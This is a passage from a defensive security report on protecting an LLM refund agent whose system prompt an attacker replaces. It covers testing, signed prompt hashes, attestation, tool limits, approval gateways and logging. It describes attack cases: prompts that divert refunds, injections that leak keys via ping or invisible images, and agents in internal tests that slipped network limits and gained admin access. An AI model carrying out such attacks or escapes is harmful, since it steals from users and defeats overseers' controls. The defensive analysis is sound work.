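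When a prompt changes the agent's behavior only under a certain condition, the tester should score requests that meet the condition separately from those that don't. *SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025), which describes the *PARASITE* attack under another title, gives the example of a prompt that changes the answer only when someone asks whom to vote for. Such a prompt would barely change the average score over all questions.

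The same applies to results from different prompts. Suppose the agent made no unauthorised payments in 60 runs with the openly dishonest prompt, but made 57 in 60 runs with a plausible edit. The combined rate of 47.5% describes neither set of runs, and an attacker would use the plausible edit.

### What a clean result means

A test with no unauthorised payments does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate under a particular altered prompt is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no unauthorised payment in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

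p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 50 clean runs, the bound is about 5.8%. An agent that obeys the altered prompt 5.8% of the time would still produce 50 clean runs one time in 20. With 300 clean runs, the bound falls to about 1.0%. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates the bound.

At the shop's 400 requests a day, these bounds are less reassuring than they sound:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Redirected refunds a day at that rate | Loss a day at $40 each |
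|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 23 | About $930 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 4 | About $160 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | About $16 |

A single unauthorised payment in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. It would also show that the agent can make such a payment, which matters more than the exact rate if the tool can do serious damage in one call.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and share the same rate. Repeating one customer message 300 times breaks this assumption in practice, particularly if the model's settings make its answers almost identical. The tester should therefore vary the requests as real customers would. A new model version, a changed tool description or an updated harness can alter the rate, so the test needs repeating after any such change.

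More runs under the same prompts don't make up for testing too few prompts. If the 300 runs consist of 60 runs under each of five altered prompts, the tester has no data about any other prompt. Even if the five were a random sample of all the prompts an attacker might write, and none of them worked, the same formula with n = 5 would give an upper bound of 45% on the share of prompts that would work.

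Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so even that bound understates the deployer's risk. Someone who knows or guesses which model the shop uses can test wordings from their own account, discard those the model refuses, and replace the shop's prompt with one that works.

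## Checking that the agent runs its approved prompt

The shop cannot count on the model to refuse a replacement prompt. Ordinary software can instead compare the prompt in use with the one the shop approved, so no person or model has to judge whether the text looks malicious. The comparison needs a trustworthy record of the approved text and a checker that the attacker cannot alter.

### From review to refusal

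For the refund agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Two people read the whole prompt, test it on the staging copy and approve it.
2. A release tool computes the prompt's hash with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
3. The tool writes a record containing the agent's name, a version number and the hash. It signs the record with a private key that neither the website nor the agent can read.
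4. Whenever the harness loads the prompt, it checks the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash from the loaded text.
5. If either check fails, the harness does not call the model. It passes the customer to staff and alerts the shop.

If P is the loaded text, R the record and s its signature, the harness runs the agent only when both of these hold:

Verify(public key, R, s) = valid

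SHA-256(P) = the hash in R

The harness should hash the same copy of the text that it sends. If it checks a file and then reads it again to build the request, an attacker can change the file between the two reads. A harness that rereads the prompt for every request also has to repeat the check each time.

If the harness refuses to run an altered prompt, an attacker who can edit the prompt can still put the agent out of service, leaving the shop's staff to handle 400 requests a day. That is better than losing up to $16,000 a day in redirected refunds, which would happen if the harness only logged a warning and kept running the agent.

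### What a hash shows and what a signature adds

A matching hash shows that the loaded text is identical to the text someone hashed earlier. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different text with the same SHA-256 hash. A match doesn't show who wrote the text or whether anyone approved it.

It also doesn't show how much the text has changed. A similarity score does, which can help a reviewer decide how closely to read a new version, but it is no basis for deciding whether the agent may run. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a tool with such a score, which is the number of distinct words two versions share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. If an attacker adds 10 new words to a prompt with 100 distinct words, the score is 100/110, or 0.91. The tool rates scores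 of 0.80 or more as low risk, and a new payee rule could need fewer than 10 new words.

A hash gives little protection if the shop keeps it beside the prompt. Someone who can write to the database could replace the prompt, then replace the hash with one that matches. A signature prevents this because the attacker cannot sign the new record without the private key. The public key and the checking code also need protection, since an attacker who can substitute their own public key can sign any prompt and have it pass the check.

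Some systems use an HMAC, a stamp computed from the prompt and a secret key. Checking a stamp requires the same key as creating one, so any program that can check stamps can also forge them. This is acceptable inside a single protected service but risky when the checker runs on the same machine as the agent.

The name and version number in the record prevent two simpler attacks. Without the name, an attacker could load a properly signed prompt that belongs to another of the shop's agents. Without the version number, the attacker could bring back an old prompt, whose signature is still valid, to exploit a weakness the shop has since fixed. The harness therefore has to enforce a minimum version, which the attacker must not be able to change either.

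### Prompts with changing parts

Many system prompts contain today's date, a customer's name or a list of tools, so a hash of the whole text would often not match the approved one. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a deployment with a manifest that lists a separate SHA-256 hash for each component, including the model, the system prompt, the tool specification and the rules for retrieving documents. The check passes only if every hash in the running system's manifest matches the expected manifest. The hashes are computed from canonical JSON, a standard format for structured data in which the same content always produces the same characters.

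The shop can divide the refund agent's prompt in the same way. The fixed template contains the payee rule and all other constant text, and its hash must match the approved hash. The tool list needs its own hash, covering the descriptions and argument types as well as the names. The shop could then detect whether a remote tool server had changed a description after approval.

The variables cannot have a fixed hash, so the harness has to check their form. A date must be a valid date, an order number must contain only digits, and a language must come from a short list. Checking the form does not protect a variable that accepts free text, because it would accept a sentence about where to send refunds as well as a name. The harness should pass free text, such as customer reviews, to the model as a user message or a tool result. It then builds the system prompt from only the checked parts.

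Harmless differences can cause false alarms. For example, two computers may store the same prompt with different line endings and get different hashes. Madatha's tool standardises line endings, blank lines and trailing spaces to keep the model's tokens stable. Doing the same before hashing would avoid these false alarms.

Each deliberate change needs a new review and signature. For many agents, this should add little work. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories, and 58% had never changed after the first saved version. But half the files were at most about four months old, so some will have changed since.

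### The Agent Trust Infrastructure test

Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) is the only design compared here that has been tested with agents running under a tampered system prompt. Nguyen and Husain designed it for agents that deal with agents in other organisations. They simulated eight organisations with five agents each, for jobs such as university admissions and financial aid.

Before ATI calls the model, it runs an attestation check that compares the model, one tool (a web search) and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with values recorded when the agent was set up. The check identifies the tool by the name of its module and function. If any of the three differs, ATI rejects the request.

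In the tampering test, the attacker added a hidden instruction to the agent's genuine prompt. Five wordings of the instruction were each run three times on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 75 trials. Software errors spoiled eight of the trials without a defence, leaving 67. A panel of five models read each transcript and voted on whether the attack had been stopped.

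| | Trials scored | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67 | 27% (about 18) |
| With the attestation check | 75 | 100% |

The 27% is how often these models refused, so it depends on the models and the wording, and newer models might do better. With the check switched on, the model never ran, because the altered text had a different hash and the code rejected it. A single trial would therefore have been almost as informative as 75. The check succeeded every time, but this shows only that it worked as designed when it received the altered text and had the correct hash to compare it with. In no trial could the attacker change the recorded hash, alter the checking code or modify the prompt after the check.

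ATI also includes checks on identity and permissions, which the researchers added one at a time. For prompt tampering, they ran only the undefended case and the case with attestation. They inferred the results for the other stages from the design.

The check did not interfere with ordinary work. With all of ATI's defences on, agents completed 92% of 90 harmless tasks, compared with 91% without them. The checks for one request took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. That excludes hashing the prompt, but hashing a few pages of text takes far less time than a model call.

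In the tested version, the checking code runs in the same process as the agent and compares unsigned values, so it can detect a changed prompt only if the machine itself has not been compromised. The check also runs only once, when a request first enters the simulated federation. If that request leads the first agent to contact a second one, the code does not check the second agent's prompt. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would check the receiving agent at every such step.

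They have also released a software package that works differently. Each organisation runs a certificate authority, a service that issues signed identity documents. The authority can write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into an agent's identity token. Each request must carry a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiving organisation compares with the token. The shop's payment company could use this to check the refund agent before accepting a payment. However, the agent's own host produces the report, so a dishonest host could sign a false one. The experimental results come from the simulation, not this package.

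### Checks at installation and inside the prompt

Madatha's tool, Rel(AI)Build, treats the instructions for coding agents like software packages. Every agent definition in its registry has a SHA-256 hash. When a developer installs a definition, the tool recomputes the hash and stops if the two hashes differ. It then writes a lockfile that lists what it installed and where each item came from, and adds an HMAC to the list.

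Madatha warns that the default key for this stamp is on the developer's machine, where any program running as the same user can read it and forge a valid stamp. The stamp is therefore useful against accidents, such as a badly merged file, but not against forgery by a malicious program or the coding agent itself. The design allows an organisation to use its own signing key instead, but the tool does not support this yet.

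Rel(AI)Build caught all 10 cases in which Madatha altered a definition after recording its hash. Madatha notes that this shows only that a hash check detects a changed hash. The check runs at installation, so it misses attacks on user machines that happen later. In NVIDIA's test, for example, a malicious library overwrote a project's instruction file while the agent was running. The tool also doesn't cover instruction files in other people's projects that a developer downloads and opens.

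*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for agents that includes a control called "authenticated prompts". The software computes a hash for each input from its content, origin and other details, and places the hash in a tag around the text in the model's input. A deployer can then reject an input whose hash is wrong and log the whole request for investigation.

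As described, this control does not protect the system prompt, despite its name. The printed examples include hashes for the user's request and the tool's response, but not for the system prompt. Other parts of A2AS give the model safety rules and company policies, which developers can put in the system prompt to save tokens. In that case, replacing the prompt would also remove those rules. A developer could add a hash for the system prompt, but Neelou and colleagues report no measurements of any of the controls.

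### When the machine itself may be dishonest

The machine's operator could get around all these checks, so outsiders need evidence that the operator cannot produce alone.

Trusted hardware can provide such evidence. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot extract. A remote verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate to determine which software is running. Intel sells processors that can do this, and Amazon offers a similar service called Nitro Enclaves.

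A signed measurement of the software does not necessarily cover the prompt. If the protected program reads its prompt from an ordinary database after it starts, an attacker can change the prompt there without affecting the measurement. The deployer has to build the prompt into the measured software or have the protected program include the prompt's hash in what it signs. In *KNOX* (2026), the protected program signs hashes of the user's request, the available system calls, the applicable regulations and the security policy derived from them, so a verifier can confirm that nobody has substituted a more permissive policy. The same method would work for a system prompt.

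Software on the receiving side should demand and check the evidence automatically. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent whose users can enter a command to request an attestation document signed through Nitro Enclaves. Separate software produces the document, so the model cannot invent it. But the agent decides when to offer one unprompted. An attacker who replaces the prompt could instruct it never to do so, and few of the shop's customers would know the command.

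*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host is malicious and may change the agent's inputs, swap the model or invent outputs. It cites social media posts alleging that developers wrote messages in the name of their own "autonomous" agents. Those posts are weak evidence and concern faked outputs, not replaced prompts, but they illustrate why outsiders may want proof.

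In VET, each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each of them. The agent then supplies a proof with each output. For a model that runs at a provider such as Anthropic, the main method is a Web Proof, which relies on an independent party called a notary:

1. The host and the notary jointly open an encrypted connection to the provider, in such a way that neither can complete it alone.
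2. The host sends the request and receives the response. The notary takes part in the encryption but cannot read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which prevents the host from changing it later.
4. The host reveals the relevant parts to a verifier, who checks the notary's signature and confirms that the request was built in the way the identity document specifies.

Whether this reveals a replaced prompt depends on the identity document. The sample document contains a hash of the code that builds the request but no separate entry for the system prompt. The hash covers the prompt if it is part of that code, but if the code loads the prompt from somewhere else, a verifier needs another hash to compare it with. VET also lets a host hide private parts of a request, including the prompt, which a verifier then cannot check. The shop already knows its own prompt, so it can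 avoid this problem by insisting on seeing the one in the request.

Web Proofs slow the agent down, particularly in long conversations, because each request repeats the earlier messages. Grigor and colleagues measured the time for one message with Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Time for one message |
|---|---|
| Direct call, no proof | 1.80 seconds |
| Proxy in trusted hardware | 1.97 seconds |
| Web Proof, first message | 2.46 seconds |
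| Web Proof, 32nd message | 6.61 seconds |

The proxy in the second row forwards requests and signs a record of each exchange. It is faster, but it handles the text unencrypted, so its hardware has to keep the text secret as well as run the right program. Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that uses the proxy for public market prices and Web Proofs for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.80 seconds on average with a Web Proof and 4.20 seconds through the proxy, either of which would be fast enough for a refund.

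VET has weaknesses that matter when money is involved. A host can reuse an old proof, because the proofs do not show when they were made, and it can hide outputs it dislikes. A dishonest notary, or someone who steals the notary's signing key, could vouch for a false exchange. A proof prevents a wrong payment only if the payment service checks it before paying.

A narrower problem is that an honest host may send the right prompt through a relay that changes it. *AEX* (2026) proposes extending the model's interface to return a signature that links the response to a particular request. If the provider signed a hash of the request it received, the shop could compare it with a hash of the request it sent. The proposal cites an audit that found 17 unofficial model services in use across 187 research papers, so researchers are exposed to this problem as well as businesses.

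### Which settings each design covers

The next table applies these designs to the settings where an attacker can change the prompt. The first row is the shop's own procedure, with the signing key and the checker kept where the agent can't access them. All the entries except the ATI test are inferences from how the designs work.

| Design | Changes it can stop or reveal | What it misses because the hostile text arrives later or elsewhere | Who could defeat it by controlling the approved value or the check |
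|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash at each load | Database, admin panel, a lone employee, supplier updates, an agent that edits its own prompt | Free text such as customer reviews, browser history, saved sessions, model routers | Anyone who can sign, and the machine's operator |
| ATI, as tested | Database, admin panel, supplier updates | Browser history, saved sessions, model routers, agents contacted later in a request | The machine's operator, and any program that can alter the recorded values |
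| A2AS | Possibly altered user messages in browser history or saved sessions | Any change to the system prompt itself | The machine's operator |
| Rel(AI)Build | A template or skill that someone altered before installation | Files changed after installation, other people's projects, saved sessions, model routers | Any program of the same user, including the agent, and whoever controls the registry |
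| VET, if the identity document covers the prompt | The machine's operator, a router the document does not name, and the same storage changes as a signed hash | Reviews or forged messages that fit the declared form of a request | Whoever can get verifiers to accept a new identity document |

Most of the checks miss hostile text in saved sessions and browser histories because it never enters the approved prompt. The shop can solve its browser problem more simply by keeping conversations on the server. The checks also miss changes made by model routers, which alter the text after the harness has checked it. Better hashing on the shop's side cannot fix that, but the shop can avoid routers it doesn't trust or use a method such as VET that covers the request as the provider received it.

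As the last column shows, the admin panel needs care. If it automatically signs whatever a logged-in user saves, an attacker with a stolen password can edit the prompt and get a valid signature for it. The second person who approves edits must therefore also approve the signing. Supplier updates have a similar weakness. The check blocks a new template until the shop approves it, but it doesn't help if the shop approves a poisoned one.

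In May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. If xAI's software had refused any prompt not signed in the company's review, the change would not have taken effect unless that person could also sign it or switch off the check. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the person could have done either.

### Why a matching hash does not make a prompt safe

The main objection to all these designs is that they check a prompt's identity and not its quality. If a careless reviewer approves a bad payee rule, the hash will still match. A poisoned template can also pass review if it handles ordinary questions well, as the chatbot prompts in *PARASITE* did.

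An approved prompt doesn't protect the agent from hostile content either. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, the agents withstood prompt injection in 51% of trials with no defence and 52% with the attestation check. Signing an agent's tool calls has the same limitation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) examines AttestMCP, which attaches an HMAC to each call to prevent tampering in transit. If an injected instruction leads the agent to make a harmful call, the call still receives a valid HMAC, as would a call made under a replaced prompt.

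Without a check on the running prompt, the shop may spend a week reading and testing a prompt and have no assurance that the live agent uses it. The check also means that an attacker has to get hostile text past the reviewers instead of quietly adding it to a database. Watching the agent's replies does not replace this check. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* distinguishes testing whether the output is acceptable from testing whether the expected components produced it.

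The objection is correct, so the agent's tools should also be limited. The check is still worth including because it adds little overhead and blocks prompt replacement through the database and the admin panel.

### What a deployer can use now

A deployer that runs its own harness can build the signed hash with standard cryptographic software. It can also buy trusted hardware, but it has to make sure that the signed evidence includes the prompt.

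The complete designs are less mature. ATI's package and Rel(AI)Build exist as working software, but neither study reports results from production use. Nguyen and Husain looked for similar features in open-source tools, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and found none that lets one organisation check the model or tools of another's agent. A2AS lists integration with common agent frameworks as future work. AEX is a proposed protocol that providers would have to adopt.

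VET is a prototype, although the notary software it uses is public. The public notary in Grigor and colleagues' tests accepted 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, or about 4,000 characters, which is too little for a long system prompt. Their own notary allowed 64 kilobytes.

The invented shop cannot insert a check before the model call, because its commercial plugin assembles the prompt. Besides asking to approve updates, the shop can ask the supplier to report a hash of all the system-role text in each request, though it would have to trust the supplier to compute the hash honestly. If the supplier refuses, the shop can check the text in its own database, but not what the plugin adds afterwards.

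## Limiting what a replaced prompt can do

If no check catches the attacker's payee rule in the refund agent's system prompt and the model follows it, the loss depends on the limits that the tools, the payment service and the network enforce.

### The confused deputy problem

The weakness is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

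Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the company that had installed it. The compiler had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

The refund agent has the same structure. The payment service accepts its calls because they carry the shop's credentials, and the payee is an argument in the call. Anyone who can control that argument can use the shop's authority to pay whomever they choose. Tymshare's user exploited this structure by supplying a file name, while a ventriloquist attacker does so by replacing the agent's system prompt.

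Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have none to give for the billing file. The shop can apply the same idea by removing the payee from the refund tool's arguments. The agent would supply only an order number, and the tool would return the money to the payment method recorded for that order, so no prompt could specify another account.

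### Rules in the prompt and rules in the tool

The shop's only rule about payees is in the approved prompt, so anyone who replaces that prompt also removes the rule. A check in the tool's code would remain.

The security company Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The assistant's tool returned the records for any patient number the model supplied. A logged-in patient asked for someone else's records and got them. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records. The same request failed, but an instruction hidden in an HTML file still extracted the other patient's records.

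Finally, Quarkslab changed the tool to compare the requested number with the identity in the login session. The tool then refused the hidden request, even under the original prompt, which contained no access rule. This was one demonstration of prompt injection in a toy application, but it is relevant to prompt replacement because a ventriloquist attacker might also leave the prompt without an access rule.

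### Untrusted models and robust models

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and companies, generalises this approach. It argues that a deployer should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, making no assumptions about how it will behave. A small trusted component outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every security-relevant action against an explicit policy before the action runs. This is meant to block prohibited actions whatever their cause.

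The paper's case studies all concern outside attackers, mostly working through hostile content, but its argument also applies to a replaced prompt if the policy is stored separately. The paper also proposes translating natural-language requirements, including those in system prompts, into formal rules. If a deployer repeated that translation every time the agent started, an attacker who replaced the prompt would also replace the policy. The deployer should therefore translate the approved prompt, and the attacker must not be able to change the resulting rules.

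Much other research focuses on making models more robust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that greater robustness can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model can require engineering work and make an agent slower and less useful. It argues, however, that natural-language instructions are ambiguous, and that a model may behave differently when a request is repeated or the input changes slightly.

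Robustness helps less against a ventriloquist attack, because the attacker's text has the rank of the system prompt. A robust model still refuses some openly dishonest orders, and it may help with decisions that no exact rule covers, such as whether a customer's complaint is plausible, which a reference monitor cannot judge. But the shop can state exactly where a refund should go, so it has no reason to leave that decision to the model.

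### Narrow credentials

The shop should start by giving the refund agent credentials with few permissions. The agent needs one key that can read orders and another that can refund existing payments. Neither should be able to make new payments or change the website. The web developer's coding agent should not have the password to the live database, which stores the refund agent's prompt.

Narrow credentials prevent whole categories of action, but they can't distinguish a wrong refund from a correct one. The payment service can confirm that the key permits refunds, but not that the customer is owed one.

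### Checks on arguments

The refund tool can make that finer check. It should look up the order and reject the call if the order is too old, the shop has already refunded it, the amount exceeds the price paid, or the money would not go back to the original payment method.

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends putting such rules in a gateway between the agent and its tools, because rules scattered across many tools are hard to audit. AWS sells a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a policy written in the Cedar language permits it. An example policy for a refund tool in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits only a user named John to process refunds, and only for less than $500.

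A check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. AWS distinguishes between a customer's membership tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, and an order quantity, which the model supplies in its call. Yet one of its examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the call, so an attacker's prompt could tell the agent to supply a recent date. The shop's tool should take the date, price and payment method from the order database instead.

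Automated analysis can find Cedar policies that permit everything or nothing. It can also show whether an edit makes a policy more permissive, but not whether the shop meant to allow the extra requests. The policy also needs access controls separate from the prompt's, because an attacker who could edit both with one stolen password would face no limit.

### Spending and rate limits

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it would allow 20 refunds of $40 to the same account if each was acceptable on its own. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension of Cedar whose rules can take earlier actions into account, for example by keeping a running total. According to the article, evaluation can slow down as the history grows, and Cedar's automated analysis does not work on these rules.

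A limit on a running total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. In AWS's example, as InfoQ reports it, three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero and all three go through. Adding up requested transfers instead blocks the third.

More important for the refund agent, AWS's *Temporal policies* documents that the history covers only one session, so each new session starts a new count. If each customer's conversation is a separate session, an attacker can divert one $40 refund from each of 20 conversations without reaching a $100 limit. The shop should keep the count in the refund tool or the payment service, where it can cover every conversation.

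A cap on the shop's total daily refunds would limit extra payments but not diverted refunds, which leave the total unchanged. A cap per payee is more useful because it limits how much any one account can receive.

### Outbound network limits

The refund agent needs to reach the model, the order database and the payment service. A firewall can block all its other connections, so that if its prompt is replaced, the agent can't send customers' details directly to the attacker's server.

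*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes attacks that leaked data through less obvious routes. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, hostile instructions made the app load an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. A shop's chat window could leak data the same way if it loads images from any address in a reply. In an attack on Claude Code, an injected instruction made the agent read secret keys and then run "ping", a connection test that needed no approval. The domain name given to ping contained the keys, so the computer sent them out when it looked up the name.

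The same paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed the agents, which were running in internal tests with some model-level safeguards off. The tests blocked direct internet access but let the agents use a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents used that service to send other requests to the internet and to communicate between supposedly separate runs. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

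The paper argues that the outside controls in such incidents had left an indirect route open. This is its reply to some critics, who conclude from the incidents that outside controls cannot contain a capable model. The reply is more reassuring for the refund agent, which has three simple tools, than for the developer's coding agent, which runs commands and may need to download packages. A deployer has to check both which services an agent can reach and what those services can reach on its behalf.

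### Two designs for human approval

Some actions need human approval because no simple rule covers them. If a customer's card has expired, for example, a member of staff may need to decide whether a new account really belongs to that customer. Approval helps only if the approver sees the actual action, because an agent with a replaced prompt could describe a payment to the attacker as a refund to the customer's new card.

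Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, address this by assuming that the agent is completely hostile. Their adversary controls the model's input, the tools, the software that runs the agent and the machine it runs on. A replaced system prompt is a milder case of the same threat. Their design, ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine.
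2. The gateway stores the call and computes a hash of its contents.
3. The approver's phone displays a card that the gateway generated from the stored call. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the approver agrees, a key on the phone signs a message that includes the hash.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. It rejects any attempt to substitute different arguments.

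In a test of the card on 609 combinations of a legitimate task and an attack from AgentDojo, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the approver saw only the agent's description, and in 3% when the approver saw the gateway's card. In all the remaining successes, the policy allowed the action without approval.

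The approver in this test was a program that compared the whole card with the expected action, so 3% is a best case. With a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation, the attack succeeded in 54% of cases even with the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. A shop using this design should therefore leave the explanation out.

Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 current language models as approvers. The models rejected 30% of attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the card. They refused no harmless requests with the description, but 16% with the card. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text in the test messages, and the rate would have been about 2% excluding those refusals. The test used only 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, all made by hand. A model used as an approver has its own system prompt, which the deployer would have to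 protect.

Even when the number of requests was limited, an attacker who kept asking got approval in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated person who sometimes missed details. Existing products may be weaker, since none of the seven agent frameworks that the researchers could check for such a limit had one within a run. A call could also change after approval in four of the eight frameworks where they could test for this.

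The separate phone made no measurable difference to security, because none of the tests compromised the display on the agent's own machine. An attacker who can edit only the system prompt cannot alter that display, so a trusted confirmation there might be enough. The phone matters if the attacker controls the machine.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar card for agents that use a web browser. Trusted code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit. The browser displays them in its own interface, which the web page cannot change, and checks the recipient and amount again as it sends the request.

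Irshad and colleagues assume that web pages are hostile and that the model may be compromised, but that the agent's code and the browser are intact. They did not test a replaced system prompt, but the card might still work under one because its details come from the web form, not the model. One part of the design adds a warning to the system prompt, which an attacker could delete, but the card blocked every attack even with that part switched off.

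The test suite contained 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, though three of the five models in the main comparison ran only some of them. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, 72% with an approval message based on the web page's own label, and 0% with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no approval step. The approver was again a program that refused every action the card marked as high risk, so the 0% shows that the software flagged the attacks but not whether a person would have refused them.

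| | *Approve What, Exactly?* | *The Verifiable Action Card* |
|---|---|---|
| What may be hostile | The whole agent, including its prompt, code and machine | Web pages and the model's output |
| What must be intact | The separate gateway and the approver's phone | The agent's code, the browser and the computer |
| Does it cover a replaced prompt? | Yes, by assumption | Possibly, if all the code is intact |
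| Attack success with a misleading approval message | 54% | 72% |
| Attack success with the trusted card | 3% | 0% |
| Human subjects | None | None |

The two sets of percentages come from different tasks and simulated approvers, so they do not show which card is better. The gateway design suits the shop because the refund agent calls a payment tool and doesn't use a browser. Its card should show the proposed payee beside the original payment method and its expiry date from the shop's records, because staff who saw only an unfamiliar account number would have no basis for a decision.

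### What the limits save and what they cost

Suppose the attacker's prompt diverts 5% of the shop's 400 daily refunds, and each diverted refund is $40. Without any limit, the attacker receives 20 refunds a day, or $800.

A cap of $100 a day per payee lets each account receive two of these refunds, because a third would bring the total to $120. If the attacker diverts N refunds to k accounts, the daily loss in dollars is

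L = 40 × min(N, 2k)

With N = 20, the loss is $80 for one account and $400 for five. With ten accounts it is $800, the same as without the cap. The attacker could also divert more than 5% of refunds. With 200 accounts, they could divert all 400 refunds without exceeding the cap, for a loss of $16,000 a day.

If the refund tool pays only the original payment method, an attacker cannot divert any money, however many accounts they have. An attacker who is also a customer could still have the agent approve refunds for goods they keep. The tool can reduce this loss by checking that the return period has not ended and, for goods that customers must send back, that the warehouse has recorded their arrival.

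Both limits also affect honest customers. The cap blocks any single refund above $100, as well as a customer's third $40 refund in one day. If 3% of refunds exceed $100, 12 customers a day have to wait for staff. Refunding only to the original payment method blocks refunds to customers whose cards have expired. If that applies to 2% of refunds, eight customers a day have to wait for refunds totaling about $320.

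| Limit | Diverted refunds paid | Loss a day | Legitimate refunds delayed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $800 | 0 |
| $100 per payee, one account | 2 | $80 | 12 |
| $100 per payee, five accounts | 10 | $400 | 12 |
| $100 per payee, ten accounts | 20 | $800 | 12 |
| Original payment method only | 0 | $0 | 8 |
| Original method, with staff approving exceptions and missing one diverted refund in ten | 2 | $80 | 8 |

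The last column leaves out the 20 customers whose refunds the attacker tries to divert. Blocking those payments saves the shop's money, but the customers still have to wait until someone pays them correctly.

The last row shows the risk of allowing exceptions. The attacker's prompt can present every diverted refund as an expired-card case, which would raise requests from eight to 28 a day. The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption, and tired or hurried staff might make more errors.

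The shop could avoid most of these decisions by letting customers register a new card on its ordinary account page, after a login check that doesn't involve the agent. The refund tool would accept either that card or the original, so an attacker who wanted to divert refunds would have to break into customers' accounts one at a time.

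## Detecting a replacement and recovering from it

Limits reduce what an attacker can take, but the shop still has to find out that someone has changed the refund agent's prompt. Asking the agent doesn't help, because the new prompt also shapes its answers. The shop needs records made by other software and needs to know who could have altered each one.

### Evidence that does not depend on the agent

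The most direct evidence is the exact system-role text that the harness sends with each request. The harness can log a hash of that text with each request and save the full text once for each new hash. The shop can then look up which prompt each request ran on, even if a check failed to stop the request.

| Record | What it could show at the shop | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| System-role text sent with each request | The attacker's payee rule and every request that used it | Anyone who can write to the log, and the machine's operator |
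| Change records | When someone edited the prompt, and from which account | The database administrator, or the supplier for its own text |
| Tool log | The payee in each refund call | The machine's operator, and any agent that can run commands there |
| Payment service's log | The account that received the money | The payment company's staff, but normally nobody at the shop |
| Network records | Connections to unfamiliar servers and the amount of data sent | Whoever runs the firewall |
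| Operating-system records | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The machine's administrator, and any program with the same rights |

These records are more useful together. If the payment log shows a wrong payee but the prompt log shows the approved prompt, the cause may be hostile content, a model error, or a router that changed the prompt after the harness logged it. The model provider's own log, if it keeps one, could show whether a router changed the prompt.

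An attacker who can edit only the prompt cannot falsify any of this, because none of the refund agent's tools can write to a log, but an attacker who controls the machine can falsify it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes attacks on agents' configuration files and on the audit functions that some agents provide, so a log kept inside the agent's own software may also be a target.

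One common protection is to chain the entries, so that each contains a hash of the one before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), a security layer for agents, combines a hash chain with an HMAC on its audit entries. But an intruder who controls the machine and its keys could rewrite the whole chain, so the shop also needs a copy of the log, or at least of recent hashes, somewhere the intruder can't reach.

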